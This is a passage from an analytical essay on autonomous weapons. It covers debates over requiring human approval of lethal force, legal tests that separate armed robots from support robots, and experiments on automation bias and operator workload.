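Arkin expects robots to have some advantages over human soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unknown figure in a doorway, but a robot can go closer and fire only if the figure shoots first. Robots could also combine information from many sensors faster than people can, and report crimes by the humans beside them. They need not share the human tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, which Arkin links to the 1988 incident in which the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

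Arkin's laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation. He expected the technology to succeed in narrow situations in wars between states, though "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until it could meet international standards.

Asaro's best reply is that an army can have most of these benefits while keeping a person in charge. Remote control already takes the soldier out of danger, so the Droid's operator can also let an unknown figure come closer before deciding. If software becomes better than people at recognising civilians, it can warn the operator. This works only if a person with good software does better than the software alone, and they won't if they ignore correct warnings or are too slow to use them. Arkin also notes that drone crews have wrongly killed civilians even with a human directly in control.

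Heyns adds that obeying the law is not all that matters. A robot set to use all the force the law allows would kill some people whom a soldier would have spared. Neither he nor Arkin shows whether soldiers spare more people out of mercy than they kill out of fear and anger. *Crimes of Dispassion* objects that the case for humane machines often rests on an idealised picture, and that killing by machine dehumanises those who do it and erodes their moral restraint.

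### Missiles, jamming and enemies who do not comply

A rule that a person must approve every engagement would weaken missile defences, and might make some useless. The Phalanx, an American gun that protects ships, has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it, according to Sari. It can find, track and shoot down a missile without waiting for an operator. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 km in 20 seconds. If eight arrived together, an operator would have two and a half seconds to consider each.

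This is a decisive objection to requiring approval for every weapon, but it does not apply to a rule requiring approval only for attacks on people. Even Asaro says a treaty could exempt missile defence. The exemption would need care, because an aircraft with a crew can look like a missile on radar.

Jamming is a harder objection to answer. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that enemies would attack the radio links of remote weapons early, which would disable any that need approval to fire. An army can reduce the problem by having a person choose the target before the link fails and letting software guide the weapon over the last stretch. That works for a drone diving at a tank but not for a gun guarding a road all night. If the Droid held its fire whenever it lost contact, Russian troops could have jammed it and walked past. But jamming also makes autonomy harder to justify because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz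 notes, nobody may be able to find out afterwards what a disconnected drone saw or attacked.

An enemy might also ignore the rule. Sparrow expected that once one country had weapons that could fight without human oversight, every other country would have a strong incentive to copy it. Arkin doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, citing Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139.

Asaro answers that no weapon is inevitable. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions did not end their use, but they made the weapons harder to produce profitably and made using them more damaging to an army's reputation. The comparison is weak in one respect, because inspectors can recognise a landmine but cannot tell from the outside whether a robot's software requires a person's approval before using force, and an army could change that software quickly.

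If only one side obeys a rule requiring human approval, its disadvantage depends on the kind of fighting. In air combat, waiting for a human decision may mean losing the aircraft, but a few seconds' delay matters less against soldiers on foot. An enemy's violations do not make it acceptable to shoot people who are surrendering, so the objection that an enemy may not obey the rule concerns military disadvantage and does not weaken the moral case for approval.

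### Which rule do the arguments support?

| Argument | Rule it supports | Does it depend on how well machines perform? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | A responsible person who can foresee roughly what the weapon will do | Yes, on how predictable they are |
| Dignity, in Asaro's version | Human approval of each use of lethal force | No |
| Dignity, in Heyns's version | Human deliberation about the attack, though not about every shot | No |
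| Legal judgment | Approval where the situation may change, otherwise limits on place, time and type of target | Yes, unless the law reserves the judgment for people |
| Cheaper wars | Limits on remote weapons in general | No |
| Escalation | Approval where a few shots could start a war, otherwise limits on place and number of shots | Yes |
| Arkin's argument | Permission for machines that obey the law better than soldiers | Yes |

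Only Asaro's argument directly supports requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force. The others justify human approval in particular conditions or are compatible with strict limits that a commander sets beforehand.

Limits set case by case are easier to weaken gradually than a plain rule. Replying to the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who found it reassuring that autonomous weapons would develop gradually, Asaro warned of a slippery slope. An army might first let a gun robot aim by itself, then let it propose targets, and then let it fire whenever its communications link fails. Each step would look small, but a rule that a person must approve the attack gives a definite place to stop. Heyns argues similarly that anti-personnel landmines could be used lawfully in a particular case but are too open to abuse to permit.

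A ban on machines choosing people as targets is simpler than requiring human approval for every use of force, and it would not restrict missile defence. But under the ICRC's proposal, a machine could still choose a tank as a target and kill the crew without anyone having considered them. The dignity argument, if sound, applies to the crew too, so it does not fully support a ban limited to targeting people. The ICRC's legal argument, that a tank's status as a military target rarely changes, supports the distinction between people and objects better.

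The ban would also have to allow for cases where a person has already chosen the target. Heyns imagines an enemy commander in a building full of civilians. An air strike would kill many of them, while a small robot could enter, recognise the commander and attack nobody else. He thinks using the robot might be acceptable if a human had identified the commander and the robot struck soon after its release.

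The case for requiring human approval is strongest for a weapon like the Droid, because its targets are people, who may surrender or turn out to be civilians, and its operator usually has time to look. Jamming is the only serious practical objection at a road junction. If an army lets the robot fire without a link to its operator, it accepts a greater risk to those people in order to hold the road.

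## How to tell a weapon from a support robot

The Droid is clearly a weapon. Frodo, the Ukrainian robot that carried a wounded soldier and later fired a weapon for border guards, is harder to classify, and so is a robot that only carries ammunition or a camera. Setting a strict rule for armed robots and a loose one for support robots would require a test to tell them apart.

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the latest known, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including remotely driven armed vehicles. It excludes unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous", along with mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system. The directive does not define "unarmed", and for "weapon system" it refers to the Pentagon's dictionary. A self-driving vehicle carrying a crate of rockets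 could count as unarmed because it has no way to fire them.

The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon distinguish it from other weapons because it selects and engages targets without human intervention, but they leave "weapon" itself undefined. The Geneva drafts, for instance, start from "one or more weapons". According to Sari, no treaty on armed conflict defines a weapon in general terms, but national manuals largely agree that it is something designed or intended to kill or injure people or to damage objects.

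Mines fit that description, so the Pentagon must have had another reason to exclude them. One possible reason is that a mine does not select targets, since, as Sari puts it, it applies no criteria to tell one from another and only reacts to whatever sets it off. States in Geneva have also left mines and booby-traps to a separate protocol that already restricts them. The ICRC, by contrast, counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. If an American robot decided for itself where to lay mines, lawyers could argue that the directive covered neither the vehicle, because it was unarmed, nor the mines, because they were exempt.

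### Four tests and one carrier

Four tests could separate weapons from support robots, and each has some basis in existing rules:

- Under the equipment test, a robot counts as a weapon if it has one fitted. The exclusion of unarmed platforms from the American directive works this way.
- Under the design test, it counts if its makers or buyers meant it to cause harm. Australia, for example, defines a weapon as a device "designed or intended to be used" to injure people or to damage, destroy or neutralise objects.
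- Under the function test, it counts if it selects targets or applies force, which are the two critical functions.
- Under the contribution test, it counts if its work leads directly to harm. The model here is the Red Cross guidance on civilians who join in the fighting. They lose their protection only while their acts cause harm in a single step or form an integral part of an operation that does.

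A soldier might remotely drive a flat-decked tracked vehicle that was built to move cargo. In one week, it brings water to a trench, hauls ammunition and evacuates a casualty. It then carries a camera on a mast and sends coordinates to an artillery unit, whose soldiers decide whether to fire. Later it lays anti-tank mines on a road and delivers a demolition charge that the operator detonates beside a bunker. At the end of the week, mechanics bolt on a machine gun that the operator fires remotely.

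| Load | Equipment test | Design test | Function test | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Ammunition | Support | Support | Support | Weapon on the way to a firing position, support on the way to a distant depot |
| Casualty | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Camera | Support | Support | Support, unless its software selects the targets | Weapon |
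| Mines | Weapon if it has a dispenser, unclear if it carries them as cargo | Support | Support, although the mines later apply force | Weapon |
| Demolition charge | Weapon once someone has wired the charge to fire | Support | Weapon | Weapon |
| Remotely fired gun | Weapon | Support, unless the mechanics' intention counts | Weapon | Weapon |

Under all four tests, the carrier is a support robot when it carries water or the casualty. Under the design test, it remains one whatever else it carries, because the factory built it for cargo, so this test is nearly useless for a vehicle that changes jobs. Basing the test on the intentions of whoever loads the carrier would add little to the equipment test, because a mechanic who bolts on a gun plainly intends the robot to shoot. The Geneva experts likewise rejected design as the basis for deciding whether a weapon is autonomous.

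People can apply the equipment test from a photograph, which is its main advantage. It fails when the important equipment is not a weapon. A carrier with a camera counts as unarmed, even though the camera may help to kill far more people than a gun would.

The function test works better for the demolition charge, since it does not matter whether the charge is "fitted" or merely on the deck when it explodes. How the test applies to the camera depends on the rest of the system. Sari explains that a weapon system consists of a weapon and the components that directly enable it to work, such as sensors, launchers and communications links, and that selection and engagement may happen in different components. If the camera's software picked a target and a howitzer fired at it automatically, the carrier and howitzer would together form an autonomous weapon, even if a soldier steered the carrier by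 hand. In this case, soldiers at the artillery unit decide whether to fire, so the camera's software only informs their decision.

Tan expects this problem to grow as weapons become parts of a larger network. That would make it harder to apply policies that classify one weapon system at a time. An inspector could examine every vehicle in such a network and find no autonomous weapon.

The contribution test covers the camera and the ammunition, but its results depend on circumstances. The Red Cross guidance treats driving ammunition to an active firing position as direct participation, but considers moving it from a factory to a port too remote. The same carrier with the same crate could therefore be classified differently from one trip to the next, so nobody could classify the robot when it was built. The test is also too broad for a rule about authorising force, because it includes carriers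 that deliver shells but cannot fire them, and their operators have no shot to approve.

The equipment and design tests are about the machine itself, whereas the function and contribution tests are about its part in an attack, which several machines may carry out together. The function test best fits the requirement that a person authorise force, because that requirement concerns the act of applying force. The contribution test is more useful for deciding which machines' information someone ought to check before authorising an attack.

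### When a robot needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. "New" generally means new to that state, so a state buying a robot armed with a gun for the first time must review it even if a neighbour has used the same model for years. The state does the review itself and need not publish the result.

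The protocol does not define "means of warfare", and countries disagree on whether the term covers the vehicle. Sari compares the US naval handbook, which excludes launch and delivery platforms from its definition of a weapon, with Swiss rules, which extend reviews to platforms that can deploy weapons. Under the American approach, lawyers would review the carrier's gun and the components the gun needs to work, but not the carrier itself. Under the Swiss approach, they might also have to review the carrier if it can deploy a weapon. Neither approach would normally require a review for hauling water, but the ammunition, mines and charges need their own reviews as weapons.

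Conversions are harder to spot than purchases. A mechanic can combine a gun that lawyers approved decades ago with a carrier that never needed approval, and nobody may notice that the result is a new weapon. The Pentagon's directive addresses this by requiring a legal review when the armed services modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, as well as when they acquire one. The narrower December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for reviews of changes to existing autonomous weapons that significantly affect how they identify, select and engage targets, or what effects they have. That would cover a software update that let an autonomous gun attack new kinds of target, but not the bolting of a remotely fired gun to a cargo carrier, because the result is not an autonomous weapon.

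Whether a system counts as a weapon can affect how much legal review it receives. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026). Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. A corrected version followed in November and may have changed these details, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Exempting a sensor makes sense if a person checks its data. If a gun fires on that data without such a check, an error in the sensor can be as dangerous as one in the gun.

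Not every state accepts the duty to review weapons in the same form. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I, although the Pentagon requires reviews under its own rules. In its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked the Geneva group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the section on reviews and testing, because it wants the whole text to become binding. At the time, the draft listed reviews among the things states "should" do. By the final evening in September, the wording was "must", according to Türkiye's statement in the United Nations transcript. Türkiye accepted this on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

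### Why an unarmed robot may still be a target

Whether a robot is a weapon and whether an enemy may lawfully attack it are separate questions. Additional Protocol I allows attacks on objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying, capturing or neutralising them offers a definite military advantage at the time. An army's supply robot will usually meet that definition, because soldiers cannot hold a trench for long without water. The protocol's special protection for food and water does not cover supplies that only soldiers use. The attacker must still avoid disproportionate harm to nearby civilians.

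An evacuation robot can have much stronger protection if it qualifies as a "medical transport" under Additional Protocol I. The term covers any vehicle, military or civilian, that is assigned exclusively to medical transportation and is under the control of a competent authority of a party to the conflict. The definition does not require a driver. The assignment can be temporary, provided the vehicle does only medical work throughout.

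A robot carrier that routinely takes ammunition forward and brings casualties back is difficult to classify. Its owners could assign only the return journey to medical work, but an enemy drone pilot who had watched it deliver shells would have little reason to believe them. A red cross would help the enemy recognise a genuine ambulance, but it does not create legal protection, and the army would have to remove or cover it before the next ammunition run. Even if the carrier has no medical status, the law forbids the enemy from deliberately attacking the wounded soldier on board. But the carrier itself might be a lawful target, and lawyers disagree about whether harm to wounded soldiers counts when judging if an attack is proportionate.

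A medical vehicle loses its protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian work, for acts harmful to the enemy. The enemy must normally give a warning before the protection ends, with a reasonable time to comply where appropriate. Having the cameras an operator needs for driving is not a harmful act, but using them to send the artillery images of enemy positions would be, because the ambulance would then serve as an observation post. The warning is meant for someone at the vehicle who can hear it and respond, but a robot's operator may be 10 km away, watching a silent video feed.

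The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows medical staff to carry arms and use them to defend themselves or the wounded, which lawyers generally take to mean light personal weapons. It does not deal with a gun on an ambulance that has no medic aboard. An army could argue that a remotely operated gun protects the casualty as a medic's rifle would, but a machine gun is far more powerful than the weapons the rule seems meant to cover, and it makes it hard to believe that the robot does exclusively medical work. If the operator fired it to help hold a position, the robot would be taking part in combat. Arming evacuation robots to protect the wounded may therefore make lawful attacks on those robots more likely.

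### Less lethal weapons and the word "lethal"

The carrier could also carry a weapon meant to repel or disable people without killing them, such as a launcher for rubber bullets. The United States treats such a robot as armed. The Department of Defense applies its directive to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force". A robot whose software chose which people to hit with rubber bullets would therefore need the same senior approval as one that chose whom to shoot with a machine gun.

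This arrangement is sensible because it is hard to know in advance whether a weapon will kill. A rubber bullet can be fatal at close range, and a machine gun often wounds without killing. The label also doesn't reliably show whether a weapon is legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using tear gas as a method of warfare, although police use it on crowds.

Weapons aimed at equipment still count as weapons under the national definitions that Sari collected, which include damage to objects. But armies and campaigners both see reasons to regulate them less strictly than weapons aimed at people. The Pentagon exempts some supervised defences against drones and missiles from its senior review. The ICRC proposes banning all autonomous weapons that target people, but would ban those that target objects only if they are too unpredictable. The label "anti-equipment" refers only to a weapon's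 intended target, and a gun allowed to fire only at vehicles can still kill a driver.

In Geneva, states debated at length whether the definition should include "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or damage objects. In den Bosch tried to address this by keeping the word and defining it as "the capacity to cause death to a person", with a further sentence to cover uses that kill nobody. Sari reports that he deleted this definition on 3 September 2025 because he thought it unnecessary to define lethality in terms of causing death.

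The December draft kept a clause stating that a lethal autonomous weapon does not fall outside the description merely because someone can use it "in a way that does not result in loss of life". Read strictly, the clause covers a machine gun used to damage a truck, but it leaves open whether a device that could hardly ever kill, such as a dazzling light, is also covered. The experts later decided to go by what a system is capable of, which points towards the broader reading.

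The word "lethal" adds nothing useful to the definition. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm cover injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths. The CCW also has a protocol on blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), so the convention has never been limited to weapons that kill. A limit on targeting people would be a more precise way to keep states focused on the gravest cases. Keeping "lethal" in the name does less damage now that the text covers injury and destruction, but governments could still use it to claim that a robot armed with rubber bullets is outside the rules.

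### Regulating functions or treating convertible robots as armed

One remedy is to regulate what machines do instead of classifying them. Switzerland took this position in Geneva in 2018, arguing in a statement that Sari quotes that what matters is "the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously". Under this approach, the carrier could drive itself to a trench to deliver water and drive itself home, but it would need a person's approval before firing at a soldier. Its owners would not have to decide whether it was a support robot. Ordinary safety rules would apply to the driving, since a two-tonne vehicle can kill someone even if it isn't a weapon.

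This approach also works for a support robot armed for its own protection, such as a supply carrier that shoots down drones attacking it. Under the equipment test the whole vehicle is a weapon, so strict rules might apply to its driving too. With separate rules for each function, software could shoot at drones under supervision, but any shot at a person would need approval. But the rules would have to define self-protection narrowly. Türkiye said for the record in September that it did not read the text as ruling out autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". If self-protection includes firing at infantry who approach the carrier, the exception would allow much of what the approval requirement is meant to prevent.

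A second difficulty is whether to judge a robot by what it can do or by what its crew let it do. According to Tan, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. The Geneva experts chose to judge by capability. This is safer because a crew under pressure can abandon a procedure in seconds, but capability is hard to judge when it depends on software. An overnight update could enable the carrier's gun to select targets, and outsiders would see no change to the vehicle.

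The other remedy is to treat any robot that can readily be armed as though it were armed. This would make it harder for an army to buy a thousand "logistics" robots under loose rules and add guns later. Switzerland goes partway by reviewing platforms capable of deploying weapons. But almost any carrier with a flat deck and a power supply can take a gun, as can a pickup truck. The category would therefore include nearly every support robot unless "readily" were defined strictly, for example as having a mounting point and ready-made connections for aiming and firing.

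The harm from labelling a support robot a weapon depends on what rules follow from the label. A rule that a human must authorise force would not affect a robot that carries water, because it uses no force. But requiring constant supervision or a full weapons review could slow deliveries and evacuations and expose more soldiers to fire. Labelling an evacuation robot a weapon might also cause confusion about its medical protection, although a national classification would not by itself change the robot's status under the Geneva Conventions.

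A more practical version would apply when a support robot is converted into a weapon. An army could let unarmed carriers operate under loose rules but require a review before anyone fits a weapon, connects the carrier's sensors to one, or installs software that selects targets. Hegseth's counter-drone memo uses a similar trigger for safety reviews. According to ExecutiveGov, the services may not repeat a review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Adding a gun is clearly a material change. The converted robot would then need human authorisation whenever it used force, regardless of its earlier work.

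The camera would remain a difficult case, because connecting it to an artillery unit may only require sharing a video link. For that kind of robot, the review should look at whether the people who receive the coordinates have the time and information to reject them.

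## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

People who receive a target from a robot can reject a bad one only if they check it. Automation bias, the tendency not to check enough, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not report it. If the Droid's software fails to mark a medic at the edge of the picture, the operator may never look there. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, an operator might fire at a farmer whom the software has marked as a soldier, even though the video shows a spade. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgment.

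### The first experiments

The best-known early demonstration is *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions on which button to press. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, the experimenters told these students, truthfully, that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not, and over 100 events the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

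On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for students without the aid. An army that measured only average performance would have approved the aid and overlooked the new errors it caused.

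The students underestimated the machine's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. An operator who says they distrust a targeting system may therefore still fail to check it.

In a follow-up, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft emergency in which a computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. The students knew how reliable each source was and generally chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make errors of commission mainly because they do not check the other evidence, rather than because they check it and dismiss it. Reading about an emergency is much easier than handling one, but if the conclusion is right, supervision depends on getting people to check the other evidence.

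In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied a version of the US Navy's Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. Sixty-four engineering students used a printed table to choose which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. Each student did this once with a computer's ranking of three candidate missiles and once without it. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they had received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

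The students decided faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong, but were not significantly more accurate. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2.4% of the time). Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of their next prototype. The computer would still work out which missiles could reach the target, a tedious task with a definite answer, but a person would choose among them unaided.

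### Recommendations about targets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received an opinion, right or wrong at random, from a "team member" that was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

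Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with experience. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of, familiarity with and use of AI. Participants with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. This chance peaked at 25% for those with moderate scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology. But the figures include people who were right to change their minds, and few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Participants who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

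In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, civilians aged 25 or under with some university education. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

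Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the result, but did not test this. The cadets were all American and took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The finding on algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. By the experimenters' count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Since only about half of the advice was correct, that would mean they rejected nearly all the correct advice. The count probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with a person's first answer, so there was no answer to change.

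People deferred far more in the simulated drone campaign in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to launch a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

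In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, which had 423, they did so in 67% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect.

These results probably differ from the cadets' partly because participants in the drone task could not look at the symbol again. The tasks and participants differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough. It fits Skitka's view that checking matters, but people don't always check the evidence on their screens. The students in the flight simulator could see accurate gauges and still followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions, probably because the joystick task kept them busy. By the same reasoning, a Droid operator who watches live video of one road should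 be better at catching a mistake than an artillery officer who receives only coordinates, or than an operator with several screens.

### Time pressure, fatigue and stakes

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people in the United States pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether both photographs showed the same person, then saw a facial recognition system's answer and could change their own answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

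Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials when they had seen the faces for two seconds and 14.8% when they had seen them for ten. The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence is weaker that hurry makes people accept more of a machine's mistakes. When the system was wrong, its advice cut accuracy by 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

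In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected people planning missile strikes to rely more on automation when short of time. The planners did use it more often, but they did not clearly change how they solved the problem.

The system's help raised average accuracy in the face experiment from 65% to 79%, but the system alone would have scored 92%. Participants accepted some of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers. This counts against Asaro's reply to Arkin, that an army can give a human operator good software and get the benefits of both. However, the participants had no information that the system lacked. A gun operator might know that a friendly patrol is due back along the road, and such knowledge strengthens the case for human approval.

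Fatigue can make it harder for people to notice their own mistakes. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, alert participants did no better with software that pointed out possible targets than without it. As they tired, their detection with the software did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

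Soldiers might take more care than participants in laboratory experiments because their decisions can kill people. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants in the drone simulation were less willing to reverse their answer after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. But *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more to lose took longer to decide and still tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong.

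Two other differences from war probably make the experiments' results too optimistic. No enemy was trying to fool the software, whereas a real one would look for disguises and decoys that it misclassifies, and could use them during an assault, when the operator is busiest. The software in the aircraft and drone tasks also gave wrong advice about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to field a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore be most likely to miss a system's mistakes when those mistakes are rare.

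### How many robots one person can supervise

Checking takes time, which limits how many robots one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure of this limit, called fan-out, in 2003, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains it. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it before moving on to the next.

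Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle four robots (a fan-out of 60 ÷ 20 + 1), because the operator has time to attend to three others while the first works alone. The fan-out would be lower if each interaction also included reviewing a possible target and so took longer.

| Added review of each target | Total interaction time | Fan-out with 60 seconds of neglect |
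|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 4 |
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 |
| 40 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 |
| 100 seconds | 120 seconds | 1.5, so one robot in practice |

An army that gives one operator twelve such robots leaves the operator about five and a half seconds for each interaction, including any decision to fire. A rule that a human must approve each attack therefore means little unless it also limits the number of robots per operator or sets a minimum time for review.

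Measured values vary widely with the task. In a search-and-rescue exercise, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for those that could not. Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). Other work cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* puts the number at eight to twelve.

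Operators can manage more robots by sending one command to a whole group, which reduces the time they spend interacting with each one. This works for moving ten vehicles to a wood but not for approving attacks on ten people the robots have found, because one of them may be surrendering.

Fan-out also helps explain why support robots need less supervision. If a water carrier could drive safely for ten minutes and then needed 20 seconds of help, one person could in theory supervise 31 of them. Arming the carriers would sharply reduce that number whenever the guns were in use, even if the driving software stayed the same.

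The formula uses averages, but attacks do not come at a steady rate. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots learning manual tasks would take up between 8.5% and 31% of one person's time, depending on the task, but notes that this does not limit how many alerts can come at once or how long they may wait. If infantry approach four gun robots at once and each review takes a minute, the operator will not look at the last robot's target for three minutes. During that time, a robot with a human in the loop must hold its fire and may lose the position, while a robot with a human on the loop can shoot without its supervisor watching.

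### Which changes improved supervision

Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students in the flight simulator. Students who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one.

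Adding a second crew member did not help either, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. This is a reason not to rely on requiring two people to approve each strike, at least if both are busy and watching the same screen.

In an experiment with professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people feel more accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. Investigators of a wrongful strike would therefore need a recording of the operator's screen as well as the operator's account, even if that account was honest.

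Explaining an AI's advice may not help people judge it, and can do harm. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people follow an AI more often, largely when it was wrong, and left their accuracy about the same. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without examining them closely. Software that explains why a figure on the road is probably a soldier could therefore make an operator less careful.

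Making people think before they see the advice, or giving it only when they ask, is more promising. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures to encourage analytical thinking reduced overtrust in AI, though its participants were planning healthy meals. Having people answer before they see the advice is not enough on its own, since participants in the aircraft, drone and face experiments all did so and many still abandoned correct answers. In the example above, forcing a ten-second pause before each decision would also reduce the number of robots from four to three.

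The best-supported approach is to give people independent evidence and make them use it. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so training cannot replace good design. A gun robot's interface could show the operator a second view that the targeting software has not used, and hide the software's label until the operator has said what the person on the road is doing. The operator would have to stop watching the other robots while answering.

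## Accidents with supervised weapons

Investigators have reconstructed several cases in which human-supervised weapons killed the wrong people. In the best documented cases, air defence crews shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. In another case, an anti-aircraft gun killed soldiers on a training range.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. It had no assigned role against aircraft.

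On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait and had begun to descend when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. They got no answer and fired, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

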